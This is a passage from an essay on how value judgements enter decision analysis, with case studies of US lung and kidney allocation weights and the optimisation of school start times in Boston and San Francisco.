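This argument also applies to tools that return options instead of a verdict. Suppose the analyst is 90 per cent sure that the district can hire enough drivers for timetable C. Someone has to decide whether that is sure enough to put C on the list. If C is listed, the board may adopt a plan that fails in September, but leaving it out may deny families the least disruptive timetable even though the district could have hired the drivers.

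Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but report how probable they are. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus, which a doctor wants to give to a child and a vet wants to give to a monkey. If the doctor considers using a bad batch 1,000 times as harmful as discarding a good one, the doctor needs a probability of about 99.9 per cent that the batch is safe. If the vet considers it only ten times as harmful, about 91 per cent is enough. At a probability of 99 per cent, the vet should use the vaccine and the doctor should not, so a scientist who only declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead one of them.

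On this view, the analyst should keep C on the list and write "90 per cent likely to be workable" beside it. An option set already treats values in a similar way, because it lists consequences and leaves people to weigh them.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 per cent. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account does not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without probabilities. Jeffrey's answer has some merit, because a person can be fairly confident of rain without first accepting a claim about their own confidence. But a report has to contain some figure, and its author has to decide when the work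 behind that figure is good enough to publish.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that values enter an analysis well before it produces a final probability. Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven experts working at the request of the paper industry disagreed about some slides and classified them by majority vote. Counting borderline growths as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to unnecessary regulation, while counting them as harmless may leave the public exposed.

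Hiding the dose from the pathologists would have only partly solved the problem. The slides showed liver damage at the higher doses, so an expert could tell which animals had received more dioxin. Douglas thinks the legitimate role of values is to help decide which errors to risk when the evidence is unclear, not to decide what the evidence shows.

Her argument is the most troubling of the three for a tool that reports options. A board can reject the analyst's weights, but it cannot easily correct a judgement already built into the figures. If a school opens ten minutes later, someone has to decide whether its families count as disrupted. Counting thousands of borderline families differently could change which timetables reach the board, but the table would show only the totals.

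The philosopher Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013. He argued that scientists can avoid these judgements by stating their uncertainty and weakening their claims until nobody can reasonably doubt them. They might give a range instead of a single number, or a conditional statement instead of an unconditional one. The pathologists could have reported tumour counts both with and without the borderline growths. Betz took as his model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors on expressing uncertainty.

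Critics reply that even careful reporting requires experts to translate their beliefs into a prescribed form. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly by considering how they must report their results. The IPCC's scale, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90 per cent. An expert whose estimate wavers between 85 and 95 per cent must choose one of these terms, and the choice may depend on whether a false alarm or false reassurance would do more harm.

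An analyst who followed Betz's advice would describe the timetables with statements such as "on cost, disruption and starts before 8:00, as measured by this survey, no other timetable considered dominates D". People with opposing values can all accept that sentence, which is a large improvement on "these are the best timetables". But the analyst could make any number of true statements of this kind, and a board will read only a few. Hedging can make each one neutral without settling which ones the analyst should report.

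### Brokers and mapmakers

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasted an "issue advocate", who tries to narrow the choice to a preferred option, with an "honest broker of policy alternatives", who tries to widen it or at least make it clearer. An analyst who recommends timetable B is an advocate, and one who presents all five is closer to a broker. Pielke saw nothing wrong with open advocacy, but he objected to experts who promote a policy while claiming only to report the science. An analyst who disliked timetable D could do this by quietly leaving out early starts.

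A broker still has to leave some timetables out, because no list can contain every possible one. That choice will reflect someone's view of which differences between timetables matter. Pielke thought a group of experts with varied views could often act as a broker better than one person. A district might also let each group of parents and staff add an objective or propose a timetable before the analyst shortens the list.

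Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch proposed a different model in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015). Edenhofer had co-chaired the IPCC's working group on limiting climate change. In their model, experts act as mapmakers and policymakers as navigators. The map shows several policy pathways, each made up of a goal, the means to reach it and the likely consequences, including side effects. They follow the philosopher John Dewey in holding that people should revise their goals when they learn what pursuing them involves, and in their model the experts then redraw the map.

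For timetable D, such a map would go beyond the three figures in the table. It might show that later high school hours leave students less time for afternoon jobs and leave younger children without an older sibling to look after them. If the board finds this unacceptable, the analyst adds childcare as a fourth objective and searches again. Mapping consequences in this way lets people correct the original problem statement, which a longer list of timetables would not do by itself. It also takes more work for each option, so a district with a fixed budget has to choose between examining more timetables, as a broker would favour, and examining fewer in greater depth, as a mapmaker would.

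### Exchange rates between objectives

Methods for comparing the options differ in how many value judgements the analyst must make in advance. Cost-benefit analysis puts a price on every effect and adds up the prices. At $1,000 per disrupted family and $500 per early-starting pupil, B has the lowest total cost at $17 million, followed by C and D at $18 million. If the price per pupil is raised to $1,000, D has the lowest total at $18 million, and B and C come to $19 million. The method gives a single answer because the analyst has already decided how much an early start for a pupil matters relative to a disrupted family and to money.

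*On the use of Cost-Benefit Analysis and Multi-Criteria Evaluation* (Munda, 2017) traces cost-benefit analysis to a principle named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Under this principle, one state of society is preferable to another if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. Analysts usually estimate gains and losses from what people pay, or say they would pay. These prices reflect how strongly people feel, which a simple vote does not.

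The amount people will pay to avoid disruption depends partly on their income. Suppose richer families would pay $2,000 each and poorer families $500. Disrupting 3,000 poorer families then counts as a loss of $1.5 million, less than the $2 million for disrupting 1,000 richer ones. An analyst could multiply the poorer families' losses by four to cancel the difference, but economists have no agreed way to choose such a weight. Munda points out that using no weight is a value judgement too, because it treats the existing distribution of income as the best one.

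The discount rate, which reduces the value of later effects, is another such choice. A benefit worth $1 million in 20 years, such as higher earnings for pupils who slept better, counts as about $550,000 today at a rate of 3 per cent and about $310,000 at 6 per cent. Cost-benefit analysis at least makes its prices explicit. If the analyst publishes a figure such as "$500 per pupil", a board member can object to it.

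Multi-criteria evaluation keeps each effect in its own unit, in a table like the one above. Munda prefers it for most public decisions because it can treat efficiency, fairness and other aims separately, and he notes that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can be one of the criteria. A board can discuss the table without setting exchange rates between the effects, but it needs a further rule to rank the options.

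Munda favours rules that compare options in pairs, with weights that express how important each criterion is rather than how much of it would make up for a loss on another. This avoids the full compensation between objectives that most participants in the Bochum study rejected. Such rules may also ignore the size of a difference, so sparing 4,000 pupils an early start counts no more than sparing four.

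They can also produce cycles, as Munda acknowledges. With equal weights, B beats D on cost and disruption, D beats C on cost and early starts, and C beats B on disruption and early starts, so no timetable wins. If the analyst had capped disruption at 4,000 families, D would never have reached the board, and C would have beaten every remaining timetable.

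## Turning values into weights in US organ allocation

The United States has too many lung transplant candidates for anyone to discuss them one at a time. Stewart, Wood and colleagues report in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (2021) that each ranking for an adult donor's lungs in 2018 contained 402 candidates on average. Transplant officials therefore need a formula before any organ arrives, and its weights have to come from somebody's values.

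The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for organ allocation under federal law, through volunteer committees of clinicians and patients. In 2018 the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that ran the network, decided to give every candidate a single score instead of sorting them into categories. It called this "continuous distribution" and began with lungs.

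### One score for each patient

Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, illustrate the idea with three attributes:

score = w₁ · urgency + w₂ · proximity + w₃ · pediatric.

Suppose each attribute runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. Proximity is high when the patient's hospital is near the donor's, and the pediatric attribute is 1 for a child and 0 for an adult.

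Suppose two adults are candidates for the same lungs. The first scores 0.9 for urgency and 0.2 for proximity, and the second scores 0.6 and 0.9. If urgency has a weight of w and proximity has a weight of 1 − w, the first patient's total is 0.2 + 0.7w and the second's is 0.9 − 0.3w. The totals are equal when w is 0.7. At a weight of 0.65 the second patient gets the first offer, and at 0.75 the first patient does, although neither patient's condition has changed.

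### Asking people for weights

Swing weighting starts with an imaginary patient who has the worst value on every attribute. The participant chooses the attribute they would most like to move from worst to best, gives that swing 100 points, and rates the other swings against it. If urgency gets 100 points, being a child 60 and proximity 40, dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

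The method makes people think about ranges. If every candidate's hospital were within 250 miles of the donor's, the swing in proximity would matter much less than if some were 4,000 miles away, so a careful participant would give it fewer points. People who are asked only how important distance is have to guess the range.

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, participants compare two attributes at a time. They say which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a participant considers urgency twice as important as being a child, and being a child three times as important as proximity. A consistent participant would then consider urgency six times as important as proximity, which would give weights of 0.6 for urgency, 0.3 for being a child and 0.1 for proximity.

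If they answer 2 instead of 6, no set of weights fits all three answers, so the program looks for a compromise. With three attributes, it can take the geometric mean of each attribute's ratios to all three, including itself:

- Urgency: (1 × 2 × 2)^(1/3) = 1.59
- Being a child: (½ × 1 × 3)^(1/3) = 1.14
- Proximity: (½ × ⅓ × 1)^(1/3) = 0.55

Dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17.

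AHP also measures how inconsistent the answers are. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), where n is the number of attributes and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of ratios, which equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent. Here λ is about 3.14 and the index is 0.068. Dividing the index by 0.58, the approximate average for random answers about three attributes, gives a consistency ratio of 0.12. Analysts usually ask people to reconsider their answers if the ratio is above 0.10. The check catches careless answers, but a participant with indefensible values can easily pass it by answering consistently.

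A well-known objection to AHP is that it allows rank reversal, which Valerie Belton and Tony Gear demonstrated in 1983. In Saaty's original version, an option's score on each attribute is its share of the total across all options. Suppose patients P and Q have urgency in the ratio 3 to 1 and proximity in the ratio 2 to 5, and the two attributes have equal weight. P's shares are 0.75 and 0.29, for an average of 0.52, which puts P ahead of Q at 0.48. If a third patient identical to P joins the list, P's shares fall to 3/7 and 2/9, for an average of 0.33, while Q's fall to 1/7 and 5/9, for an average of 0.35, which puts Q ahead. Defenders of AHP reply that copies sometimes matter because a rare thing can be worth more than a common one, but it is hard to see why that should apply to patients.

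OPTN's scores avoid this problem. Its committees used pairwise comparisons only to help choose the weights. The formula then scores each patient on fixed scales, so adding a patient to the list cannot reverse the order of two others.

### What the old lung rules valued

Analysts can also infer weights from past decisions. Before 2023 the lung rules sorted candidates into 36 ordered classes by distance, age and blood type. Within most classes, a lung allocation score from 0 to 100 ranked them by expected survival with and without a transplant. A candidate 251 nautical miles from the donor with a score of 90 came after one 200 miles away with a score of 50, because the first zone ended at 250 miles. (All distances in this section are in nautical miles.)

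Stewart and colleagues took 6,466 rankings that these rules had produced for adult donors and looked for a simple formula to produce similar ones. Their statistical model compares the top candidate with everyone below, then the second with everyone below, and so on. In the resulting formula, each point of the lung allocation score adds 0.040 to a candidate's score and each mile of distance subtracts 0.007. A 25-point difference in medical priority therefore counts the same as 143 miles. The formula's rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones.

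The researchers calculated how much each attribute could change a candidate's total. Distance could change it by 30.9 points, medical priority by 3.8, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6. Distance accounted for about 81 per cent of the combined range. In UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, the policy strategist James Alcorn recalls that many people were "shocked" to see how heavily the rules weighted distance.

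The 81 per cent figure depends on the longest distance in the data, 4,415 miles. The same formula would give distance a share of about 48 per cent if the calculation covered only candidates within 1,000 miles, and about 19 per cent if it covered only those within 250 miles. The exchange rate of 143 miles for 25 points does not depend on the range, so it is a better guide to how the formula weighs distance. But that rate is an average of two extremes, because distance had no effect within a zone and overrode medical priority between zones. Stewart and colleagues caution that the weights may not be what the policymakers intended.

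Inferred weights also do not show what a new policy should value. OPTN's lung committee used them as a starting point for discussion and compared them with the results of a public AHP exercise in 2020. UNOS chose AHP partly because it thought patients' and donors' families would find it easy to use.

### Working back from outcomes

Few people know how a weight of 10 per cent on proximity would affect patients. Papalexopoulos and colleagues, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and UNOS, therefore built a dashboard where users set targets for outcomes such as deaths, travel distance and transplant rates for children. The program then found the weights that came closest to meeting those targets.

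The difficulty was speed, since testing one set of weights required a slow simulation of the whole transplant system. The team's method had three steps:

1. Draw many sets of weights at random and simulate each one.
2. For each outcome, fit a simple formula that predicts the result from the weights, such as deaths ≈ β₁w₁ + … + β₆w₆ + γ.
3. Use these formulas to find the weights that minimise deaths while keeping the other outcomes within their limits.

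The last step applies the constraint method to weights instead of timetables, and it takes seconds. In one example, a user asked for the fewest deaths with a median distance of at most 200 miles and no fall in the transplant rate for young children. Simulated deaths fell from 1,077 under the old policy to 932. The example demonstrated the dashboard and did not forecast the effects of the policy that OPTN adopted. The simulation used patients and donors from 2009 to 2011.

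Targets contain value judgements too. The team's main formulation required differences in transplant rates by age, sex, height and blood type to be no larger than under the old policy. This rule is cautious, but it makes the existing differences the standard. The team reports that the dashboard kept the committee's discussion friendly and focused on evidence, and helped members agree where they might have quarrelled. The team is not the best judge of this because it built the tool, but it is plausible that a committee finds deaths and miles easier to discuss than weights.

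### The bend at 10 per cent

One of the committee's hardest choices was how much weight to give placement efficiency, which favours candidates near the donor. Long journeys cost money, take up surgeons' time and can damage the organ, but giving less weight to distance lets lungs reach sicker patients farther away. Papalexopoulos and colleagues plotted the lowest achievable number of waiting-list deaths against the median travel distance. In their simulations, better weights could prevent more than 100 deaths a year without increasing that distance from its level under the old policy.

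They described a placement efficiency weight of about 10 per cent as an "inflection point". Raising the weight to that level shortened journeys with few additional deaths, while raising it further shortened them more but increased deaths significantly. The committee chose 10 per cent based on this analysis.

The team found a bend in the curve where the trade-off worsens. This is not an inflection point in the strict sense, which is where a curve starts to bend the other way. In an invented example, the lowest possible number of deaths is 1,000 at a median distance of 150 miles, 940 at 200 miles and 930 at 250 miles. The first 50 extra miles save 60 lives and the next 50 save ten. The curve bends at 200 miles, but its shape cannot settle whether saving ten more lives justifies the second increase. A committee that thinks it does should choose 250 miles rather than stop at 200.

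The bend is still worth looking at because people with quite different values can agree to choose it. Anyone who would accept 50 extra miles to save 60 lives, but not to save ten, would choose 200 miles, just as timetable B suited any price between $400 and $2,000 per family. The argument works if the bend is sharp and the members have checked that their values lie within the range. It is weaker if the bend is gentle, because stretching one axis of the graph can shift where the bend appears to be.

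### A weight of 5 that was worth half a point

The new lung score took effect on 9 March 2023. Out of 100 points, it gave 25 to the risk of dying without a transplant, 25 to expected survival after one, 20 to being under 18, 10 to placement efficiency, and 5 to having donated an organ. The remaining 15 were for patients who are biologically hard to match, with 5 each for blood type, height, and antibodies that attack donor organs.

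OPTN (2024) compared the score's first year with the year before. Transplants rose 16 per cent, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting. Deaths and removals of patients who had become too sick fell 29 per cent, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. The simulations had predicted the direction of both changes, but a comparison of two years cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of other changes, such as a change in the number of donors.

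Patients with blood type O at first received fewer lung transplants under the new score. They can receive lungs only from type O donors, while patients of every other type can also use type O lungs. The old rules had generally favoured patients whose blood type was identical to the donor's, and the new score dropped that preference. According to *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023), type O patients received 276 transplants in the first three months, down from 308 in the three months before, while transplants rose for every other blood type. Type O patients were about half of those waiting, but their share of transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent.

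The committee had expected the opposite. It had kept the blood type weight low because simulations predicted that type O patients would gain and that a higher weight might be unfair to everyone else. The registry that ran the simulations then found that the program had wrongly allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so some of the predicted type O transplants could not have happened.

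The low weight also had much less effect than it appeared to. The score converted the share of incompatible donors, x, into a rating by a steep curve, (100ˣ − 1)/99. About half of donors are incompatible with a type O patient, which gives a rating of 0.091, or 0.455 points when multiplied by the weight of 5. This was the most any patient could receive for blood type, so a nominal weight of 5 per cent could move a patient by less than half a point out of 100, and doubling it would have added less than another half point.

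The revision, which took effect on 27 September 2023, kept the weight at 5 but changed the scale. Type O patients now received all 5 points, type B patients 2.24, type A patients 0.30 and type AB patients none. The committee originally put blood type, height and antibodies on the same curve, so that equal difficulty in finding a donor earned equal points. After the revision, a patient whose blood type ruled out half of donors got 5 points, while one whose antibodies ruled out half got about 0.45. Competition partly justifies the difference, because type O patients also have to share their donors with patients of every other blood type, which the percentage of compatible donors does not measure.

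Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared the periods of about six months before and after the revision. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29 per cent, adjusted for differences between the patients, but was still the lowest of any blood type. The researchers also estimated that if the revised scale had applied from the start, with the total number of transplants held constant, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and type A patients about 48 fewer. There would have been about 105 deaths on the waiting list either way, with four or five fewer among type O patients and about four more among type A patients. On these estimates, the revision does not reduce the number of deaths, so the case for it is that it shares the risk more fairly.

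### From 10 to 15 per cent

The weight on distance changed as well. According to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, the median distance between donor and transplant hospitals rose from 193 to 344 miles in the first three months of the new score. Officials later became concerned about "allocation out of sequence", in which an organ goes to someone other than the next patient on the ranked list. When this happens often, the weights no longer determine who gets an organ.

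OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* cites a preliminary federal analysis from October 2025 that linked a rise in such cases to the introduction of the lung score. The lung committee met on 17 November to review simulations of possible changes (OPTN, 2025). It voted unanimously to leave the weight on placement efficiency unchanged while it monitored the problem, according to the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026). Three days later, the OPTN Board raised that weight to 15 per cent as an emergency action (OPTN, 2025). The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, reports that the change took effect in May 2026.

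| Attribute | Weight in 2023 (%) | Weight from May 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Past living donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

The Board multiplied every other weight by 85/90. This kept those attributes in the same proportion to one another but made each count for less relative to distance. For example, the most a type O patient could receive for blood type fell from 5 points to 4.72.

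ISHLT strongly opposes the change. It argues that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had already returned to its earlier level by November 2025, and that the rise had followed wider geographic sharing, not the score itself. It also says that the Board acted before the committee had received all the modelling it had requested. It fears that hard-to-match patients will suffer, since they are more likely to need a donor from far away. OPTN expects shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance, but says that the change will not eliminate out-of-sequence allocation.

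Much of this dispute is factual. If a higher weight on distance does not make organ agencies follow the list more closely, the main reason for it disappears. If it does, the Board still has to decide how much extra risk to distant patients is acceptable for that improvement. The earlier analysis had suggested that weights above 10 per cent would lead to more deaths. A weight of 15 per cent could still be right, but the Board should say what it expects to gain from it.

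The public could comment until 3 July 2026, after the change had taken effect. The Lung Transplant Foundation counted nearly 350 comments sent through its website, which offered a one-minute automated letter. Such a campaign shows opposition, but it gives little information about how the senders would weigh distance against urgency.

Other parts of the score are also open to dispute. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, point out that patients expected to survive at least a year without a transplant get less than a tenth of the urgency points, while those expected to survive only a few days get all of them. This weighting may favour some patients too ill to benefit. They have also built a replacement for the established lung simulator, last updated in 2015, which they consider outdated and inflexible.

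### Fifty thousand kidney policies

OPTN's kidney committee used a similar process, beginning with a public AHP exercise in early 2022 (Larkin 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*). The 431 participants compared pairs of patient profiles, such as someone who could no longer have dialysis and someone who had waited 10 to 15 years. Overall, they ranked medical urgency first and placement efficiency last.

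The weights varied between groups, so the result depended on how OPTN combined them. Staff of transplant hospitals made up 65 per cent of participants, patients 10 per cent, and the general public and others about 1 per cent. Larkin gives one set of results with every participant counted equally and another with six groups counted equally. In the second set, about four members of the public had as much influence as about 280 hospital staff. Neither method is neutral, and Larkin reminds the committee that the exercise was not an opinion poll.

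The committee then decided what outcomes it wanted from each attribute, which Larkin and White list in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*. It wanted children, past living donors and medically urgent patients to keep their high priority, and patients whose antibodies rule out nearly all donors to have the best possible access. It also wanted disparities by race, sex and region to be no worse than under the existing policy. The committee replaced a blood type scale like the one that later caused problems in lung allocation. The original scale would have needed a very high weight to protect type B patients, so the new one was based on the number of candidates per compatible donor.

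MIT's program tested more than 50,000 simulated policies against these aims. The team then relaxed some limits to see what the committee could gain. It allowed the travel distance to rise by 10, 25 or 50 per cent, and it allowed transplants to fall by 3 or 5 per cent among the fifth of patients expected to live longest with a new kidney.

In March 2023 the committee sent four policies for more detailed simulation. Three of them let kidneys travel farther, which reduced disparities between regions and between groups of patients. Two of those three also gave slightly fewer transplants to the patients with the best prospects, which helped people who had waited longest. The four policies differed in how they balanced fairness, distance and years of life gained, but they all used the same rating scales and met most of the same limits, so the committee had made many of its value judgements before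 it compared them.

None of the four has become policy. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) presents the kidney project as an advance on tools that had changed little since computer simulation was introduced in 1995. By early 2025 the committee was also working on ways to reduce the number of unused kidneys and out-of-sequence offers (OPTN, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, 2025). In July the federal agency that oversees OPTN paused all new work on continuous distribution until the network had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. One committee member was disappointed and thought the two efforts could have continued side by side (OPTN, 2025). The project was still on hold in November (OPTN, 2025), and it is unclear when or whether it will resume.

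### Different answers to the same question

Participants in the kidney exercise gave distance very little importance, yet Larkin and White report that public comments repeatedly expressed concern about travel and efficiency. The participants and the commenters may have been different people, but the wording of the question may also have mattered. The exercise described placement efficiency as "a very nearby candidate". Participants were not told how far away the other candidate was until four days after the exercise opened, when OPTN added that they should assume the other candidate was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight.

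Wording can change people's answers even when the facts are identical. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the description said that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When the description said that 400 people would die, 22 per cent chose it. The structure of a questionnaire matters too, because people give an objective more total weight when the analyst splits it into several parts, as Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found in 1988. Four of the eight items in the kidney exercise concerned patients' access and only one concerned efficiency, which may have contributed to the low weight on distance.

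People also change their answers when the wording stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks and varied only the order. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, and more often when they found the choice difficult. Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied more than 400 people and found that they changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time. For some participants, the model that best explained their choices also changed between sessions.

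Participants in these studies did not have to live with the result, and a committee that debates a policy for months may give steadier answers. Some of the changes in participants' answers may be slips of attention, and others may come from further thought. If a person's values are vague, as Broome's account allows, there may be no exact weight to find, and two different answers may both be reasonable.

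Averaging over many participants reduces random errors, but not the effect of wording that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. Analysts can detect that effect only by asking the question in more than one way. They can also repeat the question on another day and report a range of weights instead of a single figure. If the weight for urgency ranges from 0.65 to 0.75, the ranking of the two adults in the first example reverses within that range, and the committee needs another reason for offering the lungs to one of them first.

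## Exploring options before choosing in two school districts

People who cannot give exact weights may still recognise a good option when they see one. Interactive optimisation lets them set limits, look at the resulting options and change their minds before deciding. The Boston and San Francisco school districts chose school hours with related methods from overlapping teams of researchers. In Boston in 2017, the researchers explored the options for the district and families saw a single timetable, which the district withdrew about two weeks later. In San Francisco in 2021, officials explored the options themselves, and the district adopted the timetable they chose.

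### Boston votes on goals and publishes a timetable

In 1990 Boston divided its public schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and planned to rotate the groups every five years. It never rotated them, and most schools still had their 1990 hours in 2017. By then elementary schools tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods. Bertsimas and colleagues, the MIT team that worked on the problem, found a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time.

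Changing the timetable was difficult partly because nobody could tell what a new one would cost without planning the bus routes again by hand. The team's model estimated this by giving each pair of schools a cost, c(S, t, S′, t′), which is low if one bus can easily serve both school S starting at time t and school S′ starting at time t′. For example, two neighbouring schools can share a bus if they start at 7:30 and 8:30, but need one each if both start at 8:30. Boston has 125 schools, and therefore 7,750 pairs. The model can also include goals other than transport by giving a single school a cost, c(S, t), which might be high for a high school that opens at 7:30.

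The program adds up these costs, changes one school's start time if that lowers the total, and continues until no single change helps. It then repeats the search from other starting points. The final timetable may not be the best, because changing two schools at once might still improve it, but tests on invented districts suggested that it comes close.

The district spent 18 months consulting the public and held 17 meetings, according to the Jamaica Plain Gazette. Meanwhile, the researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. On 6 December 2017 the School Committee voted unanimously for a policy that set goals for future timetables. The next day the district published one timetable for the following school year.

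The timetable would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. It would also have saved the district $12 million a year, according to the team's later paper, *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. But 85 per cent of schools would have had to change their hours, by a median of one hour.

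### What families objected to

High schools could start later only if the buses served other schools first, so some elementary schools would have opened at 7:15 a.m., including a few that had been starting at 9:30. WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) describes the School Committee's next meeting, where one mother spoke of young children waiting for a bus at 6:30 a.m. A single mother of five said she couldn't afford after-school care for the extra afternoon hours. Other families worried about students' afternoon jobs or about managing three different bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan.

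The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the plan as fairer. At the time, 10 per cent of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31 per cent of Black pupils and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. The plan would have equalised these early starts by making them more common for every group, at just under half of each. The results were better across all ages combined. About 54 per cent of each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with only 39 per cent of white students before.

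Joi Ito, an MIT professor, recalls a photograph of the protesters in which nearly all were white, although white families made up about 15 per cent of the school population (Ito, in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*). Two civil rights organisations, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, also opposed the plan, so the opposition cannot be explained only by privileged families protecting their good start times. The organisations argued that poorer households have less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust. A timetable that shares out start times equally can still burden families unequally, because a parent with a flexible job can adjust to a two-hour change more easily than one who works shifts.

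Chang withdrew the timetable on 22 December. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he explained that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The teachers' union welcomed the decision but pointed out that it would disappoint schools that finished after 4:10 and families who had looked forward to later high school starts. The district kept the new bus routes, which had caused much less trouble.

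### Why the plan failed

Ellen Goodman, a law professor writing in The Regulatory Review, mainly blames the process. The consultation reached about 10,000 people, but it did not explain how the changes would affect students' own schedules or let families try out the model. The Boston Education Justice Alliance complained more specifically in the Bay State Banner that parents had supported later starts for high schools, but nobody had asked whether they would accept earlier starts for elementary schools in return.

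Ito eventually reached a similar view. He had first criticised the city's political process in an opinion article with Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union. After meeting the MIT team, he decided that the plan was better for most people and that the district had failed to make the trade-offs clear. In September 2018, nine months after the withdrawal, The Boston Globe published an interactive article that let readers explore those trade-offs using the MIT team's data (INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*). Ito thinks such a tool would have been very useful from the start, and that people who understood the plan's aims would have agreed that it was better on the whole. The second claim is doubtful, because a parent can understand the case for teenagers' sleep and still refuse to put a six-year-old on a bus before dawn.

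Goodman also wanted a way for families to question the result for their own school. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) uses Boston as one example of why people need explanations of such results. A principal whose school had moved from 9:30 to 7:15 might ask how many more buses the district would need if the school stayed at 9:30. The analyst can answer by fixing that hour and running the program again. A counterfactual explanation works in reverse, giving the smallest change to the budget or the weights that would have kept the school at 9:30. The efficient method that Kurtz and colleagues propose works for quantities that vary continuously, so it would not apply directly to school hours, which are chosen from a list. They also suggest using such answers in negotiations. That could be difficult with 125 schools, because exemptions that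 each seem inexpensive could add up if many schools ask for them.

Some parents suspected that the real purpose was to save money. One Boston parents' group shared Ito and Crockford's 2017 Boston Globe article, *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked*, and asked whether the city was "sacrificing families' needs to save public dollars". Chang had told the School Committee that transport was "clearly a major factor" in the changes, and the district had openly made it a goal to move transport savings into classrooms. But families could not see how heavily the district weighed the savings against everything else.

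The model could have helped settle whether the parents' suspicion was justified. Bertsimas and colleagues found that Boston could reduce both early high school starts and late elementary finishes at little or no cost, so the district could have pursued those two goals without trying to save $12 million. Running the model without requiring savings would have shown how many elementary schools still had to open before 8:00. If that number had fallen sharply, the suspicion would have had some basis.

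Others think no process could have avoided the conflict. According to The Boston Globe, the algorithm "fueled the conflict and made the choices stark". Bertsimas and colleagues write that any start time at any school is sure to have fervent supporters and vehement critics. Goodman, too, thinks people who lose from a redistribution will probably object, however carefully officials explain it.

This is partly true, but the district made the conflict larger than it had to be. None of the four goals from the consultation was to limit changes to schools' hours, so the program gave no weight to keeping existing hours. Goodman suggests that running the program again with more weight on stability, especially for families with children in different schools, might have won more support. It would also have made the timetable less equitable. Boston had no chance to consider this trade-off because families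 saw only one timetable.

The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of agreement. The committee had approved goals, and people can agree on a goal such as "fewer late finishes" without agreeing on who will have to get up earlier. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the withdrawal as a delay that gave the district time to adjust the weights and constraints. They believe the model can include the families' concerns as further objectives, although each would also need a weight.

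### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020 the chief of operations for San Francisco's schools asked Arthur Delarue, a member of the Boston team, for help. A new California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00, and the district had until July 2022 to comply. Delarue worked with Zhen Lian and with Sébastien Martin, also from the Boston team. They describe the result in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

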